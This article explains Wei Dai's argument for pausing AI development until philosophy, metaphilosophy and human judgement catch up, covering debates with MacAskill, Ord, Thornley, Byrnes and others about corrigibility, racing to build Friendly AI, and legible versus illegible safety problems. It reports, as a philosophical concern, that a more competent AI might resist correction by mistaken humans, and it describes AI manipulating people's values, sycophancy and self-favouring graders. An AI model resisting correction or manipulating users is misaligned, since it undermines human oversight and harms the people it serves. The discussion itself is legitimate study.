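# Wei Dai's case for slowing or pausing AI development

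## Who is Wei Dai, and what has Dai said about pausing AI?

Wei Dai is a computer engineer whose early work was in cryptography and who has since written at length, mostly on internet forums, about decision theory, philosophy and the risks of artificial intelligence. Dai thinks that AI development should stop, probably for decades, because advanced AI will make humanity face philosophical questions that nobody yet knows how to answer. Programmers know Dai for Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash without a bank. In b-money, participants use pseudonyms and keep the accounts of who owns what, and anyone can create new money by solving a hard computing problem. Satoshi Nakamoto cited the proposal ten years later in the paper that introduced Bitcoin.

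Dai also originated updateless decision theory. On the usual account of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs when it learns something, then picks the act that looks best given those beliefs. An updateless agent instead follows the policy (a rule pairing every possible observation with an act) that would have looked best before it observed anything. Dai does not think the theory settled the subject. When another contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, described the field as having several candidate theories and no clear winner, Dai replied that the situation was "way more confusing than this".

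Most of what Dai has said about AI is in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the views are scattered, usually in replies to someone else. Dai has written about liking text because it allows more time to think before answering.

One of those replies explains where Dai's self-skepticism came from. In October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urged effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to take on the whole task of making the arrival of human-level AI go well. Dai worried that such an effort would feed people's overconfidence in their own ideas, and in a comment of 12 October attributed Dai's own self-skepticism mostly to early work in cryptography research. A cryptographer proposes a scheme that seems secure, and someone soon finds a clear flaw in it. Dai wrote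 that these short cycles "repeatedly bludgeon overconfidence out of you", and doubted that advice could have the same effect, including Dai's own old post on how to be more confident that one is wrong. One person's account proves little about anyone else, but it does explain a recurring theme in Dai's writing, which is that philosophy has no comparable test, so a philosopher can hold a mistaken view for a whole career without any event exposing it.

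In the same comment, Dai declined the label of effective altruist because of skepticism about the impartial altruism that the philosopher Peter Singer defends. Dai suspects that a movement built on that ethic attracts people who are too sure of it.

### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI pursue the aims its designers or users intend. If a user asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Rome and it books one with two overnight layovers, that is a small alignment failure, because the assistant followed the instruction literally instead of doing what the user wanted.

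*Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress, and how to tell a right answer from a merely persuasive one. When two friends argue about whether it is wrong to eat meat, the more persuasive one may win without being right. They can't look up or measure the answer, as they could with the boiling point of alcohol. How they could find out who is right is a question in metaphilosophy. *Philosophical competence* is the ability of a person or an AI to reach correct conclusions on questions that have no agreed method or test, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

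*Human safety problems* are dangers that come from people rather than from AI disobeying them. Human values and judgement developed under ordinary conditions, and they may fail when AI gives people new powers, puts them in new situations or exposes them to skilled persuasion. Similarly, someone who managed a modest salary sensibly for twenty years might win ten million in the lottery, take on flattering advisers and end up ruined, even though the bank carried out every instruction correctly.

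Dai's case depends on distinguishing these problems, since a well-aligned AI could leave the other two unsolved or even make them harder to solve. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai considers a *corrigible* AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai argues that because people are weak at both strategy and philosophy, such an AI would often have to accept "correction" from humans who are wrong about very important matters. If the AI were more competent than they are, it would be hard to give it a good reason to comply.

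### The record from 2011 to 2026

Dai suggested trying to delay AI as early as 2011, in a LessWrong post on strategy.

For some years afterwards, much of Dai's effort went into recruiting people to work on the underlying problems. In *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), Dai guessed that philosophers stayed away from AI partly because they did not know how much of the work was philosophical, and so listed problems they could work on. These included decision theory, the ethics of infinite populations, how an AI should combine the preferences of its different users, and the nature of philosophy itself.

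By 2023 people were publicly debating whether to stop AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading AI scientists and the heads of major laboratories had signed a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A comment in the forum discussion that followed, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, is recognisably Dai's from its content. It argues that during a pause people now alive would die of old age while waiting for cures that AI might have brought. Anyone who supports a pause must therefore either think catastrophe quite likely or give great weight to future generations, and if they are wrong they risk having committed "a kind of moral atrocity". The comment adds that progress against ageing would make slowing AI easier to defend. It also contains the other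 half of Dai's position, that as technology grows more powerful, people have more chances to make irreversible mistakes by answering philosophical questions wrongly.

Dai was blunter in 2025. On 11 October, in the first of several replies to MacAskill, Dai wrote that at least one of the risks on MacAskill's list would probably stay unsolved "without a long (e.g. multi-decade) AI pause". The list covered risks other than an AI seizing power, such as manipulation by AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that might be conscious. Dai also worried that people recruited to work on these risks would come to stake their livelihoods and standing on having good solutions, and would then be harder to persuade that development should stop.

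In 2026 Dai argued for pausing AI development now rather than when AI roughly matches human ability, the timing MacAskill favours.

In June 2026 Dai gave an interview to Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. To protect Dai's privacy, Forethought released the audio as an AI narration of an edited transcript. Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AI systems is bound to lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed AI "superpersuasion", how competition for status distorts moral argument, and what Dai calls *illegible problems*, which are safety problems that leaders and policymakers cannot see or do not understand. Forethought's published list of topics does not include a pause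 itself, but the topics it lists are the reasons Dai gives for wanting one.

Dai's underlying concerns hardly changed over these fifteen years. In 2025 Dai was still worried about the problems listed in 2019, but had gone from presenting the remedy as something to try, to something measured in decades, to something to begin at once. Some of that change may reflect whom Dai was answering, since the 2025 comments were replies to people who proposed to press on. But Dai has also described the change directly, in a comment addressed to philosophers.

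### The question to philosophers

The exchange began under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025). The essay estimated how much AI companies gain by using more computing power for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. On 24 October Dai called it a very bad sign that one of the few people with both philosophical training and a concern for AI safety was working on forecasting. Dai wrote that either such people were misjudging how best to use their time, or they were right and the world had even more urgent problems.

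Ord took this well and admitted to having had a similar internal debate. Ord thought philosophical work was probably the more important half of Ord's research, but it was harder to know whether it was on the right path, and fewer people wanted it. People in the AI field, Ord added, had little interest in such work and probably would not use it when deploying their systems unless its author went to great lengths to persuade them. Dai found this alarming, and said that companies together worth trillions of dollars were settling philosophical questions with almost no professional philosophers, which Dai compared to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

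Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had moved to AI safety full-time, offered a different explanation on 1 November. He argued that the problems on Dai's 2019 list are extremely hard. A serious attempt at any one of them probably takes a book, its author will probably not be confident of the answer, and other philosophers will not be convinced. His example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to settle the foundations of ethics and persuaded very few colleagues.

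Dai replied on 3 November, agreeing that many of the problems were very hard and that working on them was probably not the most useful thing an individual could do at the margin. But the list was six years old, from a time when it was less clear how soon AI would take off or how many philosophers would care once it did. Dai had still hoped then that a significant fraction of all philosophers would either take up the problems unprompted or be "called to arms" by a civilisation-wide safety effort with enough resources, including time, to do the work. Instead, Dai wrote, "nearly the completely opposite of this" had happened.

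Dai then wondered why philosophers who have published estimates of existential risk from AI (the chance that it destroys humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects) still give figures of around 10%, when events had come out near the most pessimistic end of what Dai had thought possible. In Dai's view, the transition to advanced AI looked set to happen while most of the philosophical problems remained wide open or thoroughly confused, and AI researchers seemed almost entirely unaware of this or indifferent to it. Dai asked why these philosophers were not also arguing that philosophical difficulty makes AI safety harder than many people think and is "an additional reason to pause/stop AI".

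Dai is adding to the familiar reason, which is that engineers may fail to control what they build. The additional reason would remain even if they succeeded.

The comment is less conclusive as evidence about what philosophers believe. Dai named nobody who held the 10% figure, and inferred that people who held it had left philosophical difficulty out of their calculation because they didn't mention it. They might have considered it and decided that it adds little, as Thornley, who replied on 7 November, had done. Thornley wrote that developers should build corrigible assistants with no philosophical views of their own to impose, and probably will, and that people could then use those assistants to work on the hard questions. Thornley accepted in principle that if solving the problems before transformative AI arrived would make the future much better in expectation, their difficulty would be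 another reason to slow down. Dai and Thornley agree that the problems are important and hard, but disagree about whether solving them can wait until AI can help.

### What Dai has and has not specified

Other people have summed up Dai's position more neatly than Dai has, and their phrases are easy to mistake for quotations from Dai. The best known comes from Will Aldred, who was considering a grant programme for work on metaphilosophy. In December 2025, in the comments on MacAskill's essay, Aldred wrote to Dai, "your plan A is an AI pause (+ human intelligence enhancement)", and wanted to know what plan B was. The enhancement part means making humans more intelligent, for example by embryo selection, before or instead of building superintelligent AI.

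Dai's answer on 22 December quoted the question and discussed plan B without disputing the description of plan A. Dai wrote that if there were no way to pause, good strategic advice from AI would help a great deal, because humans are "really terrible at strategy" as well as at philosophy. Aldred's summary is therefore fair, though the wording is Aldred's. It also agrees with Dai's unprompted remark on 20 October that people with enhanced intelligence might come of age during a pause and greatly speed up the work. Aldred's comment also says that a sane world would pause AI for decades, but Dai did not write that passage, in which Aldred was drafting a position that MacAskill might hold.

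Dai has said little about how a pause would work in practice. In these exchanges Dai writes of "an AI pause", "pausing AI development" and a need to "pause/stop AI" without distinguishing them. Dai does not say whether this means a ban on training models above a certain size or a halt to AI research in general, which would be very different policies. Nor does Dai name a body that would enforce the pause or explain how it would bind a country that refused to join. Michael Dickens, who also took part in the discussion, wrote in April 2026 that even a later pause, at human level, would need an international agreement, defined red lines and a means of enforcement, such as tracking the specialised chips that train AI. Dai has described a more modest role, which is "to coordinate with, or avoid interfering with" the people trying to bring a pause about.

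In the comment of 20 October 2025, Dai's example of a near-optimal policy was to pause until the overall risk from AI had fallen to some acceptable level. Dai added that the right rule might be more complex and involve various tradeoffs. Dai did not put a number on the acceptable level or say who would decide that the world had reached it.

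## Why would unsolved philosophy be a reason to wait?

A good long-term future, as Dai argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Examples are which beings matter morally, what makes a life go well, and how much a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth. With the conclusion that Dai drew in later years, the argument runs:

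1. How well the long-run future goes depends on the answers to such questions that people act on.
2. People answer them slowly and go on disagreeing.
3. Advanced AI will soon force decisions that presuppose answers, and some of those decisions will be irreversible.
4. AI should therefore wait until people understand philosophy much better, or until AIs can do it reliably.

In 2019 Dai stopped short of the last step and used the argument to show that AI is harder to get right than it looks. Even if engineers solve every technical problem, Dai could see only a few ways for things to go well:

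- People solve the important philosophical problems first and build the answers into the AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, and so can program an AI to reason about philosophy for itself.
- An AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulated people.
- The world halts technological progress after advanced AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people spend thousands or even millions of years on the questions.
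- AIs obey their users, and enough users care about getting philosophy right to secure a mostly good outcome.

Dai thought that competition, poor coordination and flaws in human judgement made all of these hard to reach. A commenter, Shmi, distrusted any claim outside mathematics that something can happen in only a certain number of ways. The complaint is fair, because Dai began with three routes and added two that other people proposed.

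The premise about the future is also disputable. Societies get by without agreeing on ethics, and Forethought lists whether a good future needs philosophical agreement, or only well-designed institutions, as a topic of its 2026 interview with Dai. Much depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. Dai has conceded that a country can probably recover from bad economic policy. It may not recover from *value lock-in*, which means fixing today's idea of what is good so that nobody can revise it. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, by Dai and Kokotajlo, lists premature lock-in as a separate danger.

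### Metaphilosophy as a research problem

Dai sees philosophy as how people approach questions for which they have no established method. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, also from 2019, Dai suggests that it may work on any problem but is "painfully slow", so people have gained most by using it to find faster methods. They used it to work out how science should proceed, then left individual questions to scientists, and they did something similar with logic and decision theory. Dai proposes doing the same for philosophy itself. Success would mean understanding how people philosophise, or how they ought to, at least as well as we now understand what doing mathematics involves.

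Mathematicians can end an argument by producing a proof. Dai compares this with the class of problems called NP, where finding a solution may be hard but checking one is quick. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that would settle every question. Dai models this with the *general Turing machine*, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and halts, but a general one may keep revising what it has printed. It has solved a problem once its output is correct and will never change again. Nothing marks that moment, so an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. Philosophers who keep changing their minds may likewise be converging on the truth without being able to tell.

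Philosophy's slow progress also counts against Dai's conclusion. If thousands of years of work have produced so few final answers, a few more decades may not produce them either. The case for waiting is stronger for metaphilosophy, because very few people have tried to solve it. But even there, one commenter on the 2019 post objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking them into manageable pieces, but bad at answering them. If so, a pause might at best produce a new science with its own methods, which Dai could welcome, though nobody can plan when that would happen.

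### How an obedient AI can still do harm

Dai described the human side of the problem in two posts from December 2018, which LessWrong lists under *Human-AI Safety*. Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system trained on one range of cases often behaves erratically outside it, a problem known as *distributional shift*. An attacker can also craft *adversarial examples*, inputs that look ordinary but make the system fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of these weaknesses. An AI trying to help could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, offer them temptations far stronger than today's video games and social media, or present them with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

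Dai illustrated the problem with unfamiliar situations by imagining a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. Would it be wrong for the player to shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first if the player never plans to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Human instincts did not develop in conditions like these. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

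Deliberate manipulation adds a further risk, because Dai expects attackers to have the advantage. An AI learning to change someone's values can easily measure its success by whether the person adopts the new ones. Protecting that person is harder to learn, because a defending AI must distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting the person off from all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop their moral growth.

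An AI safety researcher replied that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly, notice that a case is strange and distrust their first reaction. The researcher added that such reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might lead at least some people to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly discussion. But Dai said that it often fails in the shorter run, and cited Nazism and cults as cases in which human persuaders had already exploited its weaknesses. A capable AI would search for such weaknesses much harder than those persuaders did.

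Suppose a woman controls a large charitable foundation and asks her AI assistant how the foundation could do the most good. The assistant is obedient and honest. It has learned which kinds of argument she finds convincing, and it presents a case that only total happiness matters. She looks for a flaw and finds none. She then asks it to draft a charter that permanently commits the foundation to maximizing total happiness and hands control to AI agents, so that no future trustee can weaken the commitment. The assistant warns her that this can't be undone and asks her to confirm, and she does. Ten years later a philosopher finds the mistake in the argument, but nobody has the authority to change the charter. The assistant did everything she asked, and she could have corrected it at any point before she confirmed, but she didn't know that it needed correcting. A government deciding how to use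 the resources of space could make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

### Why AI might learn philosophy late

AI developers train their systems using very large amounts of data, quick and easy feedback, or both. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, software can check a mathematical proof, and a persuader can see whether the listener agrees. Philosophy offers few examples that everyone accepts as good, and long-range strategy may take decades to succeed or fail. Dai therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, coding, technology and the manipulation of people more than philosophy and strategy. Other LessWrong contributors have added that companies stand to make more money by automating science and technology.

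Dai's 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compared the difficulty of getting AI to do philosophy well with image generators' trouble drawing hands. Good pictures of hands were a small part of the training data, and hands take many shapes. But hands are well understood, anyone can spot a bad one, and developers can always take more photographs. Dai argued that philosophy has many of the same difficulties and none of these advantages. In a saner world, Dai wrote, many philosophers and AI researchers would be working on this problem, and people might be debating whether to pause AI until metaphilosophy caught up. Image generators later got much better at hands, as Dai noted under the post. This is consistent with Dai's view that hands were the easier problem, but it isn't evidence about philosophy.

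Training an AI to imitate philosophers may not be enough for it to do philosophy well. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both with experience. A developer might train a model to imitate how philosophers evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it rates highest. This would leave out the other two parts. There is little data on how people come up with new arguments, and no direct record of how a thinker's judgement gradually changes. Dai accepts that this shortcut might work, but sees no way to be confident that it would not end in disaster.

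Dai also makes the stronger claim that AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. If models learn to make plausible arguments before they learn to make correct ones, they could fill the subject with convincing errors. They could also persuade people with bad ideas that those ideas are good. Dai sees early signs of this in *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, and in reports of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots.

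Dai also pictures a debate as a tree, where each argument branches into counterarguments and those branch into more. The tree grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion, so an AI that explored a thousand times as many arguments would get only about six rounds further. Someone has to judge which branches are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature often judge differently. AI could also make the literature too large for any human to read in time.

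Exponential growth alone does not make a problem too hard for AI. The tree of possible chess moves also grows exponentially, and computers play chess far better than people. A chess program can learn which positions are promising because every game ends in a result. The tree is a serious obstacle in philosophy because philosophy provides no such feedback.

### The evidence so far

AI has advanced fastest in the areas Dai's explanation would predict, such as mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems have since started working on open research problems.

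Language models are known to be weak at judging work that has no fixed standard. Developers often use them to grade written answers, and researchers have repeatedly found that the models tend to favour their own output.

Neither finding settles much about philosophy. The olympiad results show that AI can sustain long chains of reasoning, which philosophy also needs, but philosophers, unlike mathematicians, don't agree on what counts as a correct argument. The other finding, a bias in today's models, may not hold for later ones.

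The direct evidence of how well AI does philosophy is mostly people's impressions. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, ranks current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates, but there is no agreed test that could confirm or correct this ranking. The lack of a test is a problem for optimists, who cannot show that AI has become good at philosophy, and also for Dai, whose prediction that philosophy will lag is hard to refute even if it is wrong.

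### Can people leave the philosophy to AI?

Thornley proposes building corrigible assistants first and working on the hard questions later with their help. This would remove most of the urgency if everyone put off irreversible decisions in the meantime, which corrigibility allows but doesn't ensure. Dai doubts that everyone would wait. If AI also speeds up technology, new philosophical questions will arrive quickly and need answers, and many people will be tempted to accept whatever their AI concludes.

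A sceptic commenting on the 2024 post argued that people would not willingly hand power to AIs they knew were bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that he was uncertain about many of the sceptic's points, and that this uncertainty "leaves a lot of room for risk". Around the same time, Dai worried that AIs might seem to improve at philosophy without improving enough, leading many more people to trust them. Some trust has since appeared. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman describes a year of online discussion about academic philosophers who actively embrace AI in their research. Their enthusiasm does not show whether their trust is misplaced.

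Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. One reason is that general intelligence gave humans some ability at philosophy even though evolution never selected for it, and the same might happen with AI. In the first of two plans the essay describes, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy that is better than its own, and models' tendency to favour their own output is a bad sign. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast discussion, Fin Moorhouse also doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

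The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent AIs that reason by different rules, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on philosophy. This makes good use of the available feedback. But as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, ethics may depend on having the right starting intuitions, and success at forecasting or physics would not show whether an AI had them.

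A more modest defence compares AI with the people who will be in charge. Dai's December 2025 exchange with Will Aldred included the claim that Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public. Dai replied that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and asked what Grok, the model from Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy. Better advice than leaders would otherwise get is still worth having, but it may not be enough. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, and thinks that even AIs somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably leave most of the future's potential value unrealised.

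Optimists also expect philosophy to move quickly, because it needs thought and not experiments. The philosophers Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could affect their field as much as the invention of writing did. In the exchange with Aldred, Dai similarly suggested that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, which has to wait for experimental results. This is hard to reconcile with Dai's usual forecast unless AI could produce philosophy quickly but not reliably. Experiments slow scientists down but can also expose their errors. Without experiments, AIs might produce centuries' worth of philosophy in a month, and people would still need a way to tell whether it was any good.

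### Is there a problem to solve?

There may be no correct way to do philosophy, in which case humans just reason however their instincts and upbringing incline them to. When a commenter suggested this under Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai called it "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. Another commenter thought it made the work more urgent, because people would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing decisions to AIs smarter than themselves. That is a reason for care, but a pause would then give people time to agree on how to reason rather than to discover the correct way, and they might never agree.

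Others think Dai has defined the problem too broadly. A commenter on the same post called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. A later critic on LessWrong worried that Dai could define a problem that has no solution, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as a pause. The critic thought people with different values could bargain their way to perhaps 80 or 90% of the value of the future without first agreeing on the truth. If so, the downsides of a pause would have to be weighed against the remaining 10 or 20%. The estimate assumes that people understand their own values well enough to bargain for them, and Dai gives reasons to doubt that in his posts on human safety.

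## Why does Dai oppose racing to build safe AI first?

For years, the leading plan among people who worried about AI was to build a *Friendly AI*, a superintelligent AI that reliably acts for humanity's good, before anyone built an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew many of them to the subject, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its early years, its staff talked of building a Friendly AI themselves. Dai objected in 2004, suggesting that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and looking into ways to raise human intelligence.

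### Smarter people first

Dai developed the objection in the 2011 post on strategy, arguing that people below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seem at best barely clever enough to build a dangerous superintelligence. A Friendly one is at least as hard to build, and probably harder, since it would be a strange coincidence if both required exactly the same intelligence. So even with unlimited money, people as they are now probably couldn't build a safe superintelligence, though they might be able to build a dangerous one.

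Dai's alternative was to use embryo selection or cloning, which could greatly increase the number of people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Meanwhile, anyone who shared Dai's worry could try to delay all significant AI work until these children had grown up and become researchers. Dai thought this plan was more likely to succeed, and that if it went wrong, human values would be more likely to survive.

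One commenter pointed out that people build things using accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species built both windmills and space shuttles. Dai replied that the argument covers at most the next hundred years, because enhanced humans, or human minds running as software, would probably arrive within that time. This makes the threshold a claim about how fast people can work, which is more plausible than a fixed limit on what they can ever do. But Dai had not measured either difficulty, and described the judgement as a feeling.

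Another worry was that commercial and political pressure would produce a dangerous AI within a few decades, before any enhanced children grew up. Dai answered that Friendly AI would probably come too late as well, and that trying to build it had drawbacks. People are competitive, so one team's attempt encourages others. Unless the team kept almost perfect secrecy, its ideas and code would leak to builders who cared less about safety. The team might also build a dangerous AI by accident, and people who are building an AI are in a poor position to campaign for holding AI back. Friendly AI cannot be easier to build than dangerous AI, but enhancement may be, even if dangerous AI turns out to be easy, so enhancement has a separate chance of arriving in time.

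Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a 2008 paper that Dai quoted. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans built a Friendly AI first, but that people who wanted this should speed up enhancement instead of asking him to slow down. He reasoned that working on Friendly AI does no harm if AI is much harder than enhancement, but that waiting could be fatal if AI is easier, just as building a 747 may be easier than enlarging a bird to that size. He added that enhancement has safety problems too, that he was not confident in the comparison, and that he might change jobs if a better route appeared.

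This reasoning assumes that work on Friendly AI has no side effects. Dai considered a case in which dangerous AI and enhancement are about equally hard, and Friendly AI is much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then draw people and money away from enhancement, making it more likely that dangerous AI comes first.

In December 2025, Steven Byrnes raised a more damaging objection to enhancement, in a comment he described as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He wrote that today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and have done more to advance the dangerous kind, so having more of them would probably bring the world to the same place sooner. Dai had expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and be less tempted to neglect safety, but Byrnes saw little connection between raw intelligence and good judgement about AI. Neither had systematic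 data, though Byrnes could point to existing geniuses. His objection is much weaker if AI development is paused while the enhanced children grow up, as Dai proposed, but the plan then depends on that pause.

### The case against MIRI's plan

In 2013 Dai shifted the argument from intelligence to philosophy, asking in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* how a Friendly AI team could ever justify believing that it had complete and correct solutions to a wide range of philosophical problems. Judging by past attempts at these problems, such a team is very unlikely to have them.

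Dai reopened the debate on 3 December 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, also listed as "Racing For AI Safety™ was always a bad idea, right?". MIRI's defenders can say that nobody knew then how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it proved easy. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy:

- The team would have relied on its own *metaethics*, a theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, however controversial that theory was among philosophers.
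- A small team had little chance of finding every hidden safety problem in time.
- Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted them with it.
- The plan predictably inspired others to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money.

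Dai thinks that even if the team had finished its AI, no small group could have had good enough reason to be confident it was safe. Switching it on would therefore have been reckless, and a cautious team would have left it off, which would have made the project pointless.

A commenter replied that if the team had a real solution, had checked it three or four times and had worked out a sane way to govern its use, it should probably go ahead. Dai answered with an example from cryptography. Schemes with published security proofs have turned out years later to be insecure, even though other researchers had every incentive to find a flaw, because the proofs made false assumptions about what an attacker could do. The commenter objected that this argument would rule out too much, since experts do build systems that are probably secure. Dai did not demand certainty, but he would have been more comfortable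 if thousands of leading researchers had examined the design over years or decades, in something like the open process the US standards agency NIST uses for encryption. A team that relied on speed and secrecy could not have allowed such a review.

Dai's charge that the plan inspired rivals is weaker. His evidence is that Shane Legg first heard of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that talking about superintelligence and trying to build it are separate decisions, and this evidence concerns the talking. He doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, whose approach was very different. In 2004, Dai himself had recommended more publicity about the dangers. The evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's talk of superintelligence helped start the race, but not that the plan to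 win it did.

Byrnes accepted the other four faults but thought any project to build superintelligence would share them, even an international one. He believed the plan's defenders had always known it was bad but thought every alternative was worse, so Dai could not refute them by listing its faults and had to offer something better. Dai pointed to the 2011 proposal. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the world can hold off building superintelligence for long enough.

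The participants also disputed what the plan had been. Dai first called it a plan to take over the world, then changed the wording after discussion. Habryka, a contributor who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers, remembered them as mainly trying to solve alignment, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. Dai thought that people at MIRI differed in their intentions and that Yudkowsky was the keenest on building something himself.

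Yudkowsky has since given up on racing to build safe AI first. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, argues that AI researchers understand their systems so poorly that good intentions offer no protection, and that everyone will die no matter who wins. Dai also wants to stop the race but thinks it is a mistake to rest the case entirely on the technical difficulty of alignment. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post from the previous month, Dai raised the possibility of a breakthrough in alignment, after which the public would see no further reason to wait even though many other dangers would remain.

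In late 2025, in a thread of short posts called *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai traced three harmful "founder effects" to Yudkowsky. One is racing to build safe AI. Another is the belief that metaethics is solved, which makes decision theory look like the most important open problem in philosophy for AI safety. The third is the belief that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers can solve them along the way. Dai admitted to perhaps arguing too weakly against these ideas because they had benefited Dai, whose work on decision theory the field had welcomed.

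One researcher strongly disagreed with Dai, arguing that people need to race to build Friendly AI while also trying to ban the dangerous kind. The researcher meant solving alignment as fast as possible, not beating other people to it, which makes this race cooperative, unlike the adversarial one between companies. The researcher also argued that the final solution must be technical, because even very successful governance only buys time. Some of Dai's objections don't apply to a cooperative race, because people who would be glad to see someone else finish first give rivals less reason to hurry. But their ideas can still reach careless builders, especially if they share their work openly. Another participant pointed out that MIRI had not been cooperative in the period Dai was criticising, when it kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build superintelligence.

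### Philosophers at the AI companies

Dai sees the same do-it-yourself attitude to philosophy in today's companies. In the October 2025 exchange with Ord, Dai said the companies were worse off than a collider project without physicists, because engineers have at least studied physics. Dai doubted that alignment researchers were required to study ethics, which also has no settled results for them to learn. Companies might be avoiding philosophers because professional ethicists have a poor record elsewhere. Dai's example was medicine during the COVID pandemic, when bans on human challenge trials stopped researchers from deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. But Dai took this as more evidence that civilisation isn't ready for advanced AI, not as a reason for researchers to trust their own philosophy.

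The only professional philosopher Dai knew of at these companies was Amanda Askell, at Anthropic. Thornley replied that at least a few philosophers there were already working on alignment, and by early November Dai had heard that Joe Carlsmith was joining them. In 2026, a growing number of AI laboratories were hiring philosophers, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, an NPR report by Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026). Google DeepMind is one of them, according to Калінін (2026), in *Від безробітних до затребуваних*. Some companies recruit philosophers before they graduate, according to MSN's *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Economist.

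Hiring philosophers does not by itself give alignment teams the professional oversight that Dai found missing. MSN's examples are mostly about how AI products behave, such as using Socratic questioning to make them less eager to please. Iason Gabriel, a senior philosopher at Google DeepMind, credits efforts to build in humility with an industry-wide fall in hallucinations, or confident false statements. He may be right, but many other things about the models changed over the same period. None of the examples involves a philosopher with the authority to delay a release, or work on how to tell whether an AI's philosophical conclusions are correct.

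Dai had spent years asking for more philosophers in AI safety, but felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing about Carlsmith's move. Dai woke up one morning in November 2025 with the explanation, which became the post on legible and illegible problems.

### Legible and illegible problems

The argument goes as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can understand some safety problems, which Dai calls *legible*. They are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while they can see that such a problem is unsolved.
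2. They may well release an AI that still has *illegible* problems, because they don't see or understand them.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait. Release comes sooner, which leaves less time for the illegible problems.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and may increase it.
5. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

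Dai thinks explaining illegible problems is more important than trying to solve them directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't know it has.

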